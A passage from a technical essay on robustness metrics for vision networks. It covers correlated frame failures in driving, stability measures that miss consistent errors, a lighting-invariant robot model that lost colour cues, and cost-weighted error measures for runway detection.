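which here means anything from 0.1% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues make the usual assumption explicit when they read probabilistic robustness as a long-run frequency over independently generated changes. Real tilts, lenses and weather seldom change independently 30 times a second.

Which pattern is worse depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a car acts on the majority label of the last five frames. If the settings are independent from frame to frame, the vote fails only when at least three of the five frames fail, which has a probability of about $10^{-8}$ for each group of five and at most 0.002% over the whole minute. If the car has a fixed bad tilt, every frame fails and the vote doesn't help. In a fleet of 10,000 cars with permanently fixed, random tilts, about ten would fail constantly in that scene, even though the fleet's average failure rate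 would be only about 0.1%.

In a moving scene, the violating region may shift from frame to frame. A fixed tilt of 12 degrees might then cause errors in scattered frames, or the regions might overlap so that one angle causes errors in most frames. An average over separate images and random settings would not distinguish these cases. The overlap can be extensive, as Watanabe and colleagues' robot tests show. They searched separately on each of three sets of tasks, and each time they found a single spotlight setting that made every run in the set fail. The robot's 15.4% success rate under random spotlights does not show how many fixed settings would be nearly as bad.

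The best remedy is to sample whole drives instead of single frames, with settings that stay fixed, drift or jump as they do in use. A tester can then record the share of drives with at least one failure and the longest unbroken run of failures. The statistics of random sampling still apply, but 4,600 successes must now mean 4,600 independent drives, which requires much more testing. For a fixed tilt, a tester can do less work by holding each angle in turn, running the network on many scenes and looking for angles at which it fails on most of them.

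### Stable but wrong

A network that labels every image "runway" has a violation volume of zero, so $E$ is needed to reveal the problem. But researchers do not always have true labels for the transformed images. Zhong and colleagues used them for classifiers, but when they added rain and fog to driving scenes, they counted a steering angle as correct if it was close to the network's output for the clear image. A network that consistently steered off the road would have passed. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by excluding images that the network misclassifies before any transformation, since repeating a wrong answer is not a meaningful kind of robustness.

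That still misses a subtler failure, in which training for stability removes information that the network needs. Watanabe and colleagues retrained their robot model on images with randomly changed colours and lighting. On the simulated tasks described above, the retrained model's success rate varied little with the lighting: 79.4% in normal light, 77.4% under random spotlights and 78.8% under the setting chosen to defeat the original model. But it had learned to ignore colour, since it did just as well (80.1%) on grey images, where the original had failed every time.

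A real robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, with colour as the only clue, as in the zero-degree case of Xie and colleagues' argument. In normal light, the original model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the retrained one in 48.8%, and about 90% of the retrained model's failures came from picking up the wrong ball. When Watanabe and colleagues kept hue (whether a colour is red, green or blue) unchanged in training and varied only the other properties, success rose to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. A second model often confused the colours even without the spotlight. The same change raised its success from 18.8% to 55.0% under the spotlight, but only from 47.5% to 51.3% in normal light. A test of stability under lighting changes should therefore include tasks that depend on colour and report accuracy in normal conditions next to $V$.

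### Errors with different consequences

$V$ and $E$ count every failure equally, so a missed ball and an arm that swings a metre off course each count as one failed run. Watanabe and colleagues also measured how far the robot's arm strayed from its normal path in runs that failed because of the spotlight. The average was 12 cm under random spotlights and 22 cm under the chosen one. In another set of tasks, the arm strayed by as much as 115.5 cm.

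The natural correction is to replace the count by an average cost. If $c(\hat y,y)$ is the cost of the output $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$, the measure becomes

$$S(x)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\rho}\big[c\big(f(T(x,\theta)),\,y\big)\big].$$

With a cost of 1 for every error and 0 otherwise, $S$ equals $E$.

Runway detection shows why it matters how serious each error is. A network finds the runway in a camera image, and other software uses its position to work out where the aircraft is. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that errors in the first stage carry through to later ones and could compromise the entire landing guidance system. Suppose network A fails to detect the runway at 1% of the settings, and the crew notices and breaks off the approach. Network B places the runway 40 metres to one side at 0.1% of the settings,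 without any warning. B's error share is a tenth of A's, but if an unnoticed misplacement is 1,000 times as harmful as an abandoned approach, B's average harm is 100 times as high.

A weighted comparison often needs only a rough estimate of how much worse an unnoticed misplacement is, so it can work despite the main objection to weighting, that nobody can give an exact figure. Here B is worse as long as the misplacement is more than ten times as bad, and few people would dispute that it is. An average can also hide a rare disaster among many harmless errors, so it is safer to set a separate limit for each class of error, with a lower permitted probability for more serious ones.

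The harm from an error also depends on when it happens. If one pixel covers 0.02 degrees, a ten-pixel error shifts the runway's estimated position by about 10 metres from 3 kilometres away, but only 1 metre from 300 metres away. There is more time to correct the larger error. Neither a count of changed labels nor a fixed tolerance in pixels accounts for this.

Proofs for aircraft have so far dealt with simpler outputs. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) checked an Airbus prototype against three common image changes and noted that authorities such as the EU's aviation safety agency might require confirmed robustness. It left larger networks and simultaneous changes in brightness and contrast to future work. Cohen and colleagues' verifier, also built with landing in mind, handles only classification for now. They name object detection as the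 next step. A proof for object detection would have to show that the network still finds the runway and limit how far the detected position can move.
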